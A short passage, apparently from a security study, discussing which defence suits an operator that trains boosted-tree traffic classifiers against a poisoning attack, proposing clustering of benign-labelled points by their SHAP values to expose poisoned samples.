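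The main study's operator, by contrast, trains boosted trees on its own traffic, so it has all the data but few vetted points. Clustering is the only defence in the table that both suits this operator and has been tested on this attack. The operator could also adapt the idea behind active paths by clustering the benign-labelled points by their SHAP values, which can be computed for boosted trees too. Poisoned points that look ordinary in the four top-ranked features might still stand out by how much each feature contributed to their benign classification.
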